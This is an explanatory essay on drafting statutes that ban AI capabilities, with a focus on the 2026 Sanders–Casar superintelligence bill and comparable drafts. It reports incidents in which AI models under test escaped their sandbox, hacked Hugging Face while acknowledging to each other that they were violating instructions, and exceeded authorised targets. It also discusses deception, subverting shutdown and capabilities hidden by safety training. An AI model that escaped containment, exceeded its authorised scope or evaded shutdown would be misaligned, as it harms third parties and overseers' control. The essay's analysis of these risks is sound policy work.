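# Writing a prohibited AI capability level into statute

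## What it means to ban a capability rather than an amount of computing

A capability prohibition is a legal rule that forbids making or using an artificial intelligence (AI) system because of what the system can do. The most prominent draft is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw systems that exceed human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

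A capability ban applies regardless of how much computing went into the system. A compute cap instead limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, whatever the model turns out to be able to do. Developers can count operations, but it is much less clear that anyone can establish what a model is able to do early and precisely enough to justify a prison sentence.

### How a model comes by its abilities

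An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the long computation that sets them. A program feeds the model data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating these steps until the output improves.

Post-training is any training after that first large run. A common form is fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as training the base model further for a particular application or to make it more useful in general, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions. Post-training costs far less than the first run and can greatly change what the model does.

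A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or other models to work with. On its own, the model only turns one string of symbols into another. A scaffold can run the code the model writes, store its notes, or split a large job among several copies of the model. Testers often use the word "harness" for the scaffold in an evaluation.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a test. The tester tries different prompts, allows more time for reasoning, adds tools and repeats the attempt. Weak elicitation produces a low score that looks the same as a lack of ability.

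A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, though those two runs used different levels of reasoning effort. With effort set to "high" in both, the gap was wider, at 54.8% against 99.9%.

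Suppose a statute had set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a duty or ban begins, at 80% on this benchmark. Astra would be legal when tested in one harness and banned when tested in the other. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), recommends testing with the settings its own products use. The higher score seems the right one for a ban, since the danger depends on what someone can get the model to do rather than on how well it performs under neutral conditions. But the threshold would then apply to the model's score in the best harness built so far, and someone may build a better one next month.

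### Input, capability, behaviour and use

A law about AI can forbid an input, such as operations or chips; a capability, which is what a system can do; a behaviour, which is what a system did; or a use, which is what a person did with it. To address unauthorised computer intrusion, which is getting into a computer system without the owner's permission, a law could forbid certain inputs to AI systems, systems that are able to intrude, intrusion by a system, or a person's use of a system to intrude.

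An input rule restricts the resources used to build AI. Sanders had introduced one earlier the same year, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the text from Sanders's office, defines what is banned in terms of buildings, equipment and server racks, which an inspector can see and photograph. An input rule meant to prevent computer intrusion would limit chips or the size of training runs, on the theory that large runs produce the models that are good at hacking, and it would not need to mention hacking.

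A capability rule would forbid a model that can break into computers, whether or not it ever does. Tests for this ability exist. The programmer Simon Willison lists GPT-6 Astra at 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5%. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" in a list of dangerous capabilities that a new federal department would see removed. But whether an attack is authorized depends on the circumstances, not on what the model can do. An intruder breaking into a hospital's network uses the same skill as a security firm the hospital has hired to look for holes. A rule about capability therefore has to drop the word "unauthorized" and forbid the skill itself, along with a good deal of defensive work.

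A behaviour rule applies only after a model has done what the rule prohibits. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes that intrusion and similar ones by Anthropic's and Meta's models. A law could hold the developer responsible each time this happens. The evidence would be server logs, so nobody would have to argue about what the model might have done in other circumstances.

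A model that is more skilled at intrusion does not necessarily exceed its permitted scope more often. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to check whether models exceed their scope when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra, which is more skilled at intrusion, never did. However, the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release Astra in September 2026 and found that it behaved worse than Sol. A capability rule would restrict Astra before Sol, but a behaviour rule that relied on OpenAI's figures would restrict Sol first.

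A use rule governs what a person does with a model. Computer-crime statutes already work this way. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access computers without authorisation, and having a model write the commands is no defence. What a person can do with a model is also a separate question from what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that even if a model cannot create malware, inexperienced programmers may be able to use it to do so. A ban on "models that can hack" would not cover that model.

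A law about capability can forbid the danger itself before it causes harm. Rules on behaviour and use take effect after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable for burglary, but Sanders and Casar are worried about an event after which there may be no working government to bring charges, so they want the law to apply beforehand. Input rules do apply beforehand, but they forbid only a stand-in for the danger.

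### Why a capability is hard to write down

Philosophers call a property like capability a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that an object can have a disposition without ever showing it. The usual example is a glass, which is fragile even if nobody strikes it. A capability leaves no evidence until somebody tests for it, whereas chip purchases leave invoices and intrusions leave logs.

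Harding and Sharadin's definition has the same form. Roughly, a model has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried" (they use quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents). How reliable it must be depends on the capability. They note that for some harmful capabilities, like producing hate speech, one success in any situation may be enough to worry about. Intrusion seems similar, because a model can easily attempt it thousands of times and only has to get in once.

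A more mathematical version appears in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models. A capability is present in a model *M* when

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \;\geq\; \tau$$

and when small changes in wording do not make the result disappear. Here *Q* is the range of tasks, *P* the range of prompts, *m* the measure of success on each attempt, and τ (tau) the level that the average has to reach. Researchers can fill these in as suits the experiment. A legislator has to fill them in for everyone. For intrusion, is *Q* a set of unpatched home routers or the network of a bank? Does *m* count getting in, or getting in undetected? A model might pass easily on one choice and fail completely on another, and the phrase "able to break into computers" does not settle which is meant.

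It is also uncertain what *M* includes. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat the surrounding software, or scaffold, as a condition of the test, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines a vase. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention and that adding a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model. The choice of boundary matters little in research, but in a criminal case it may decide who the defendant is, because if the scaffold is part of the forbidden system, the person who wrote the scaffold may be the one who built that system.

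A developer may not know that its model has the capability. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material survives a blow, but most philosophers would say it is still fragile; they call the packing a masker. Safety training can mask a capability in the same way. Harding and Sharadin cite "jailbreak" prompts, which get models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Poor elicitation is a more ordinary masker. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "puzzled" when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew long. Changing those two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Unlike OpenAI, which stood to benefit from a higher score, a company that faced dissolution for one would have a strong incentive not to look for such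 problems.

Published research will often be little help to a court. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, write that a statement about a model's capabilities, without an account of how the testers elicited them, is "a claim about a testing configuration". They audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. An expert witness could make the same mistake as TNW, which acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

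Some abilities, which Harding and Sharadin call "benchmark-resistant", have no good test. Their examples include abilities that most humans lack, such as novel scientific discovery, and abilities that would be dangerous to create in order to measure. A ban on superintelligence involves both kinds.

Finally, a capability can appear after the model is finished. David Lewis (1997) wrote in *Finkish Dispositions* that "dispositions come and go, and we can cause them to come and go," giving the example of glass-blowers, who anneal a joint to make it less fragile. With AI, such changes usually add ability, and they cost little compared with training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompting and scaffolding. They estimated that matching the improvement from most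 of these techniques through training alone would take more than five times the original compute, and for some more than twenty times, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. The figures are old and come from a review of other people's results, but the paper's governance concern, that a wide range of actors can make these improvements, has held up well. In 2026 Strands Agents claimed, in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, that its own open-source harness had raised the score of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is even roughly right, an outside team achieved a nearly perfect score without Anthropic doing anything.

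Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accounts for later modification by covering a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. But "easily" leaves the ban's scope unclear, since what is easy depends on who is modifying the system and which techniques exist that year.

### The parts of an offence, and when it is complete

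A criminal offence of this kind combines forbidden conduct, a forbidden object, a mental state and a penalty. According to the bill's sponsors, the conduct is developing or deploying, and the object is artificial superintelligence. The penalty is up to 20 years in prison for a person and forced dissolution (a "corporate death penalty") for a company. The sponsors' press release does not mention a mental state.

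The mental state, meaning what the accused must have known, intended or disregarded to be guilty, matters a great deal when the law bans a capability. If the statute requires knowledge, a developer who never runs the decisive test has a defence. If it requires no mental state at all (strict liability), a developer who ran every known test and missed something could go to prison. Recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, falls between the two and is probably where a careful drafter would start. Under any of these standards that requires a mental state, it must be that of a person or a company. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but those messages do not show that anyone at OpenAI knew.

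An offence is complete once all its elements are present together. Under a compute cap, the crime of training a prohibited model is complete at the first operation over the limit, and a counter can show when that happened. Under a capability prohibition, it is complete when the weights first support the prohibited capability. This happens at some point in the middle of a run, which nobody can identify until someone stops to test the model. Before the capability appears, the developer has at most attempted the crime, and attempt normally requires proof of intent.

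*Developing* is broader. It plausibly includes post-training and writing scaffolds, so an outside programmer could commit the offence using a model that was lawful when its maker released it. *Possessing* is a continuing state that can begin without any act by the holder. If the law counts abilities that a model would show under better elicitation, the discovery of a new technique could reveal that everyone with a copy of the weights had possessed a prohibited model all along. Without a knowledge requirement, that would be harsh on anyone who had downloaded an openly published model.

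*Deploying* is complete when the developer puts the system into service. It is the easiest of these verbs to comply with, because the developer can test the finished model first and hold it back, but it also comes last. The models that got into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a ban on deployment alone would have covered them only if it counted a company's internal tests as deployment.

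## The bills and model laws written so far

Scientists drew up lists of forbidden capabilities before any legislator did. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement in Beijing with five "red lines". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award. They wrote that an AI system should be unable to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help, to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or to keep misleading its designers and regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. They also wrote that AI should not make weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to design, and that no AI system should take actions to increase its power unduly.

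Unlike the line on copying, which forbids an ability, the line on power forbids a behaviour, so a system that could seize power but never tried would not cross it. A statute would have to choose between the two approaches. The scientists did not have to choose because their statement carried no penalty.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much shorter. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The U.S. Senate's 2026 draft of Sanders's data center moratorium quotes this demand in its findings, the part of a bill that gives reasons and has no legal force of its own. The findings also quote an earlier open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.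 That phrase would set a capability threshold if there were an agreed way to measure power. The operative part of the bill restricts data centers rather than AI capabilities.

### From announcement to bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, nearly three weeks before its text was available. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. They cited the summer's incidents as their reason, above all the July breach at Hugging Face. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Sanders's office also presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, OpenAI had said much the same, and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models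 outpaced its safeguards.

The bill goes further than those promises. The companies had said they would stop if safeguards were missing, which left them free to continue once they had built some. The bill bans superintelligence even when a developer has excellent safeguards. It is also stricter than the 2025 statement, whose signatories named two conditions for lifting a prohibition.

The sponsors released the bill on 23 September. It had no number at the time, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but is now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group.

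### The definition of superintelligence

The sponsors have described what they would ban in more than one way. Their earlier summary defines superintelligence as covering systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release of 23 September describes a system that exceeds human performance across "most domains". A model that equals people at translation, programming and bar exams arguably meets the first description already. To meet the second, it would have to outperform people in more than half of what a court counted as domains.

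Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligence if it has sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity or, in the release, to destroy it. Meeting either test is enough, so a system could fall under the ban without being better than humans at most things. The summary gives overthrowing or "undermining" the US government as an example of disempowerment, whereas the release mentions only overthrowing it. Dropping "undermining" was probably wise, because a model that wrote effective propaganda might undermine a government, but few people would call it superintelligent.

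*A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence as the acts the bill would prohibit. Without the ban on acquiring, a company could buy or download a finished model from a foreign developer who had committed no offence under US law.

### The precursor characteristics

The bill's most immediate effect would be on systems that nobody claims are superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the bill, quotes the relevant text. The bill uses the term "superintelligence precursor characteristic" for any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it names six. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them.

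The list begins with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and it includes circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. In this field, "uplift" means help that gets someone further than ordinary sources such as textbooks and search engines could.

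Some of these traits have little to do with superintelligence. A model that automates AI research could clearly help produce a more capable successor, but it is hard to see how the ability to help someone design a chemical weapon, though dangerous, would lead to a machine that outperforms humans at most things. The list seems to combine steps towards superintelligence with abilities that are dangerous in themselves. A legislature could reasonably want to restrict both, but the label "precursor" describes only the first group.

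The definition's scope also depends on whether the six traits are the whole definition or only examples. If they are examples, the general phrase "could lead to" would largely determine what the definition covers, and it could include a longer memory or a better way of checking mathematical proofs, since either might be a step on the way. If the list is complete, a developer at least knows which six things to test for. Even then, deception is an awkward entry, because almost any chatbot can produce a convincing lie when a user asks for one, and a model that plays a bluffing game well literally has the capacity to deceive humans. A drafter who meant models that mislead their own developers during safety tests could have written that, as the Beijing scientists more or less did.

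According to Reason, the offence covers deployment "either internally or externally". Internal deployment includes a laboratory's use of an unreleased model for its own research, which is the most obvious place for automated AI research to happen. The offence also covers funding, which extends it to investors, and possession, which extends it to anyone who keeps a copy of the weights.

The ban would fairly clearly apply to some systems already in use. The sponsors claim in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories develop today. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is compatible with Reason's conclusion. A program that reads medical scans has none of the six traits, while the flagship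 models of OpenAI and Anthropic probably have several, if the sponsors describe them correctly.

### The pause and the approval process

The bill has separate rules for advanced AI that is not superintelligent and has not shown a precursor trait. Developers would have to stop work on these systems from the day the bill became law until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Tom's Guide describes these systems as meeting "certain technical requirements", so this part of the bill relies on more than a judgement about what a model can do.

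An advisory board of experts would help the department write its rules. Once the rules exist, a company would need authorisation to develop or distribute such models. It would also have to submit a plan to the department before starting development and get its final approval before releasing the model to the public. The department could monitor systems throughout their life.

The bill ties the end of the pause to the rules, but the sponsors' summaries give no date for them. Federal agencies often take more than a year to write a major rule, and this agency would first have to be created. It would answer to the President. A president who disliked the scheme could leave the agency without staff, which would prolong the pause, or appoint people who would end it quickly by writing very permissive rules.

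The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. According to the sponsors, it would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, but the destruction of superintelligence. A developer whose model had a precursor trait might therefore be able to keep the model by removing the trait. This assumes that a capability can be removed reliably, rather than just masked with safety training.

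The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause unless other countries agree to one.

### Who could go to prison, and for what

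Reason reports that the bill's criminal penalties cover both intentional and reckless violations, a mental state requirement that the sponsors' press release does not mention. A prosecutor would not have to prove that an executive knew the model could automate AI research. It would probably be enough to prove that the executive was aware of a serious risk that it could and went ahead anyway.

A recklessness standard deals fairly well with a developer who avoids running the decisive test. Someone who reads a worrying internal report and then cancels the evaluation has consciously disregarded a risk, even without learning the result. It is less clear how the standard applies to a developer who ran every known test and got reassuring results. Anyone who works on frontier models must be aware that some risk remains, so a court would have to decide whether that risk was large enough to make continuing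 a crime.

The penalty of up to 20 years applies to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals", according to Tom's Guide. An executive who approves a training run is presumably a decision-maker. An engineer who starts the run on instructions may not be one, although the same engineer working alone at home would count as unaffiliated. This avoids prosecuting junior staff for a choice their employer made. But in laboratories where researchers launch many of their own experiments, liability depends heavily on the meaning of "decisionmaker".

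The sponsors also want to punish attempts to violate or circumvent the prohibitions. An attempt normally requires intent, so a prosecutor who charged an executive halfway through a training run would have to prove that the executive meant to produce the prohibited capability, which is much harder than proving recklessness. Intent would be easier to prove if the executive had told investors that the company was building superintelligence.

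A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. Reason refers to "federally chartered AI companies", which suggests how Congress could dissolve a company. States normally charter and dissolve American companies. If AI developers held federal charters, the federal government could dissolve them by revoking those charters.

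Forfeiture of intellectual property creates a practical problem, because the weights of a banned model are both its developer's most valuable property and what the law is meant to eliminate. A government that seized the weights would possess a superintelligence, at least until the department destroyed them.

### What happens when the Congress ends

The Los Angeles Times thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had told the United Nations the day before the bill's release that his government would encourage superintelligence. The sponsors argued that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

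Tom's Guide describes the bill as still in committee. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills still pending will lapse then. Sanders and Casar could introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get new bill numbers, need new cosponsors and start again in committee. They could also change the text, and Casar has indicated that he wants a narrower bill as well.

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. The day before, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published an estimate that progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI used in research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the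 new Congress and might attract some Republicans. He spoke of holding the process back until there was better control of the situation, which sounds more like the conditional prohibition in the 2025 statement than the permanent ban in his own bill.

A bill that prohibited only recursive self-improvement would be easier to read and perhaps easier to pass, but harder to draft. The September bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, as Reason points out. The omission does limited damage there because the prohibition relies on the listed trait about automating research. The narrower bill would need a more careful definition, since the whole offence would depend on it.

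It would also compete with a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had put together in June. The first title of that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), concerns the governance of frontier AI.

### Other drafts that name superintelligence

A year before the Sanders–Casar bill, Congress received another bill that defined superintelligence, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025 with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would have the Secretary of Energy set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers of models trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part and hand over information about their systems before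 they could deploy them.

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these features: it can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that escape human control. The later Sanders–Casar summary reuses much of this language, including the passage about easy modification, but its definition is broader because the cognitive test alone is enough. It also makes self-modification a separate ground for a ban, a far more severe consequence than under S. 2938.

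Not much in S. 2938 depends on the exact definition of superintelligence. The Energy Department would study how likely superintelligence is and advise Congress on what to do about it, so misjudging whether a system met the definition would lead to a flawed report. The penalty applies to something much easier to prove than whether a system meets the definition. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an entry on a bill-tracking site, lists a fine of at least $1,000,000 for each day a violation continues. It also shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, with one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor. A summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a larger package that includes an Energy Department evaluation programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938, along with rules on children's chatbots and online platforms. The programme in that package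 would collect data on loss-of-control scenarios.

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is closer to the Sanders–Casar bill. Alex Sobel MP introduced it in September 2026, and ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, which means an individual member of Parliament proposed it rather than the government. Such bills seldom become law without the government's help.

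ControlAI defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously harm British national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities as they do their work. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence, so nobody would have to count domains or compare a model with a typical person. But a court would have to judge what a system could do to the police, the army or a regulator that was trying to stop it, and no benchmark measures that. "Circumvent" is also milder than "neutralise". An AI system that helped a company hide its accounts from the tax authority would be circumventing a human authority, so the definition relies on the requirement of serious harm to national security to exclude such cases.

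The British bill also gives "precursors" a different meaning, which is easy to miss when comparing the two bills. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the word for things a system can do, and restricts those abilities. In the British bill, a precursor is a resource or input that someone could use to develop superintelligence, and the government would monitor and restrict it. Computing hardware is the obvious candidate.

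ControlAI had taken a position closer to the American one in its 2024 policy proposals, *A Narrow Path*. It recommended prohibiting AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems capable of breaking out of their environment, and systems whose developers could not justify in advance what the systems would be unable to do.

Two other organisations wrote complete legal texts. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill, the *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act*, in 2024. It sorts AI systems into tiers of concern, using training compute as the initial guide, and has a new federal agency issue permits for the more worrying ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in 2025. The draft defines superintelligence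 as AI with cognitive performance so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. This definition is very close to the alternative test in the Sanders–Casar bill.

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but inspectors would judge compliance by the amount of computing used rather than by that definition. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, put smaller runs under monitoring down to 10<sup>22</sup>, and gather large groups of AI chips in facilities that inspectors can watch. The cap is far below the computing that developers use for frontier models, so it would stop a great deal of AI that nobody thinks could destroy humanity. The drafters accept this because they do not believe anyone can reliably tell how close a given model is to the dangerous level.

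| Text | Term | Definition | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill (US, 2026) | Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban; up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies; destruction of the system |
| Sanders–Casar bill (US, 2026) | Superintelligence precursor characteristic | A characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, with six listed | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying the system |
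| S. 2938 (US, 2025) | Artificial superintelligence | Long-term autonomy, human-level or better cognition across most domains, and potential to modify itself beyond control, all together | Federal study and advice to Congress; daily fines for developers who break the programme's rules |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, 2026) | Artificial superintelligence | Could seriously damage UK security by overcoming human authorities | Ban on development, deployment and operation; monitoring and restriction of inputs |
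| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* (2024) | AI that improves AI, breaks out of its environment or has no known bounds | Described by ability, or by the developer's failure to justify limits in advance | Proposed prohibitions for governments to adopt |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (US, 2024) | Tiers of concern | Sorted at first by training compute | Permits from a new federal agency |
| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | Artificial superintelligence | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction | Cap on training at 10<sup>24</sup> operations; monitoring of smaller runs and of chips |

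### Laws that name dangers without banning a capability

Legislatures that have passed frontier AI laws have been more cautious. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" by its result, in which a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon, commit a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

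Several of these resemble the precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill, but a developer does not break the law by having a model capable of them. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess such risks, including the capability thresholds they use. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. California law therefore has capability thresholds in a sense, but each company writes its own, and the offence is failing to publish them, departing from them or misleading the public about them.

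California's legislature had earlier passed a bill that came closer to a ban. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after the legislature agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

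The European Union's AI Act defines a capability level by comparison with other models. A general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The level rises as the field advances, so a model can fall below it without changing. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has these capabilities, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception.

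A model above the line is legal, but its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The recitals, which explain the law's purposes, mention models that copy themselves or train other models as risks to consider, so the European drafters had some of the same dangers in mind as the scientists in Beijing. The AI Act's outright prohibitions apply to practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation, rather than to model capabilities.

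The European Commission has one power that could have the same effect as a capability ban. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Officials would decide this for a particular model after looking at evidence. The developer would face a fine for disobeying the order, but would not have committed an offence merely by building the model.

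## Superintelligence as a legal term

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" the meaning that most people in AI now use. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he tentatively defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that can beat every human player does not qualify, because chess is all it can do. Bostrom didn't need much more precision than that, because he was writing about what might happen if such a thing existed, and no criminal penalty depended on his definition.

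The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is stricter than Bostrom's definition. Its preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" excludes a system that is better than ordinary people but worse than the best specialists, a case that Bostrom's definition leaves open. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* similarly reports that the field uses the term for a theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every domain.

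A ban written in those words would start to apply very late. A system that outperformed everyone at science, engineering and computer intrusion, but was only an average judge of people, would probably still be legal, even though it could do enormous damage.

Sanders and Casar use a lower threshold. Their summary of 3 September 2026 requires only that a system "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reposted, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Neither includes a qualifier like Bostrom's "greatly" or the 2025 Statement's "significantly", so a system only very slightly better than people would count.

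The sponsors also used looser descriptions. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Sanders wrote on X of "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to Axios. A court would apply the enacted text rather than a post on X, but "smarter than any human" is close to the 2025 Statement and very different from the summary his office published the same day, under which a system could qualify by equalling people at many tasks.

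### What the later wording lets out

By dropping "match or", the sponsors excluded a system that equals people in every area without surpassing them in any. That is roughly what people in the field mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Roll Call describes AGI as a theoretical system that could equal human reasoning, and says superintelligence usually refers to theoretical AI that surpasses it. So the wording in the 3 September summary would have banned AGI as superintelligence, but that in the 23 September release would not.

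The difference matters for products already on sale. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios reported. If the summary had been law, his remark would have come close to an admission that OpenAI had just released a prohibited system, but under the later wording it would be harmless.

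The change from "a broad range" to "most" excludes systems that outperform people in many domains but fewer than half. If a court recognised 40 domains and a model outperformed people in 15 of them, those 15 would plausibly be a broad range but not most. The sponsors also removed "or tasks". The later wording would probably not cover a model that outperforms people at hundreds of tasks in only two or three domains, such as programming and mathematics.

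There is a decent case for the narrower version. Most supporters of the bill aren't frightened by an AI that is about as good as an ordinary office worker, and a ban that included it would cover a large part of the industry. But a developer can run thousands of copies of a human-level model day and night. Bostrom counted a system that does everything a human mind can do, but much faster, as one form of superintelligence. Whether such a system "exceeds human cognitive performance" depends on whether performance includes speed, which is unclear from the release. Keeping "match" would have avoided the question.

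### Five blanks

All these definitions leave someone else to decide which humans the system has to beat, which domains count, what share of them it has to win, how reliably it has to win, and how much time, money and equipment each side gets. One way to see this is to write the cognitive test out in full. A system *M* is superintelligent when

$$\sum_{d \in D} w_d \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\Pr\big(s_d(M, c) > s_d(H, c')\big) \geq \rho\big] \;>\; \theta$$

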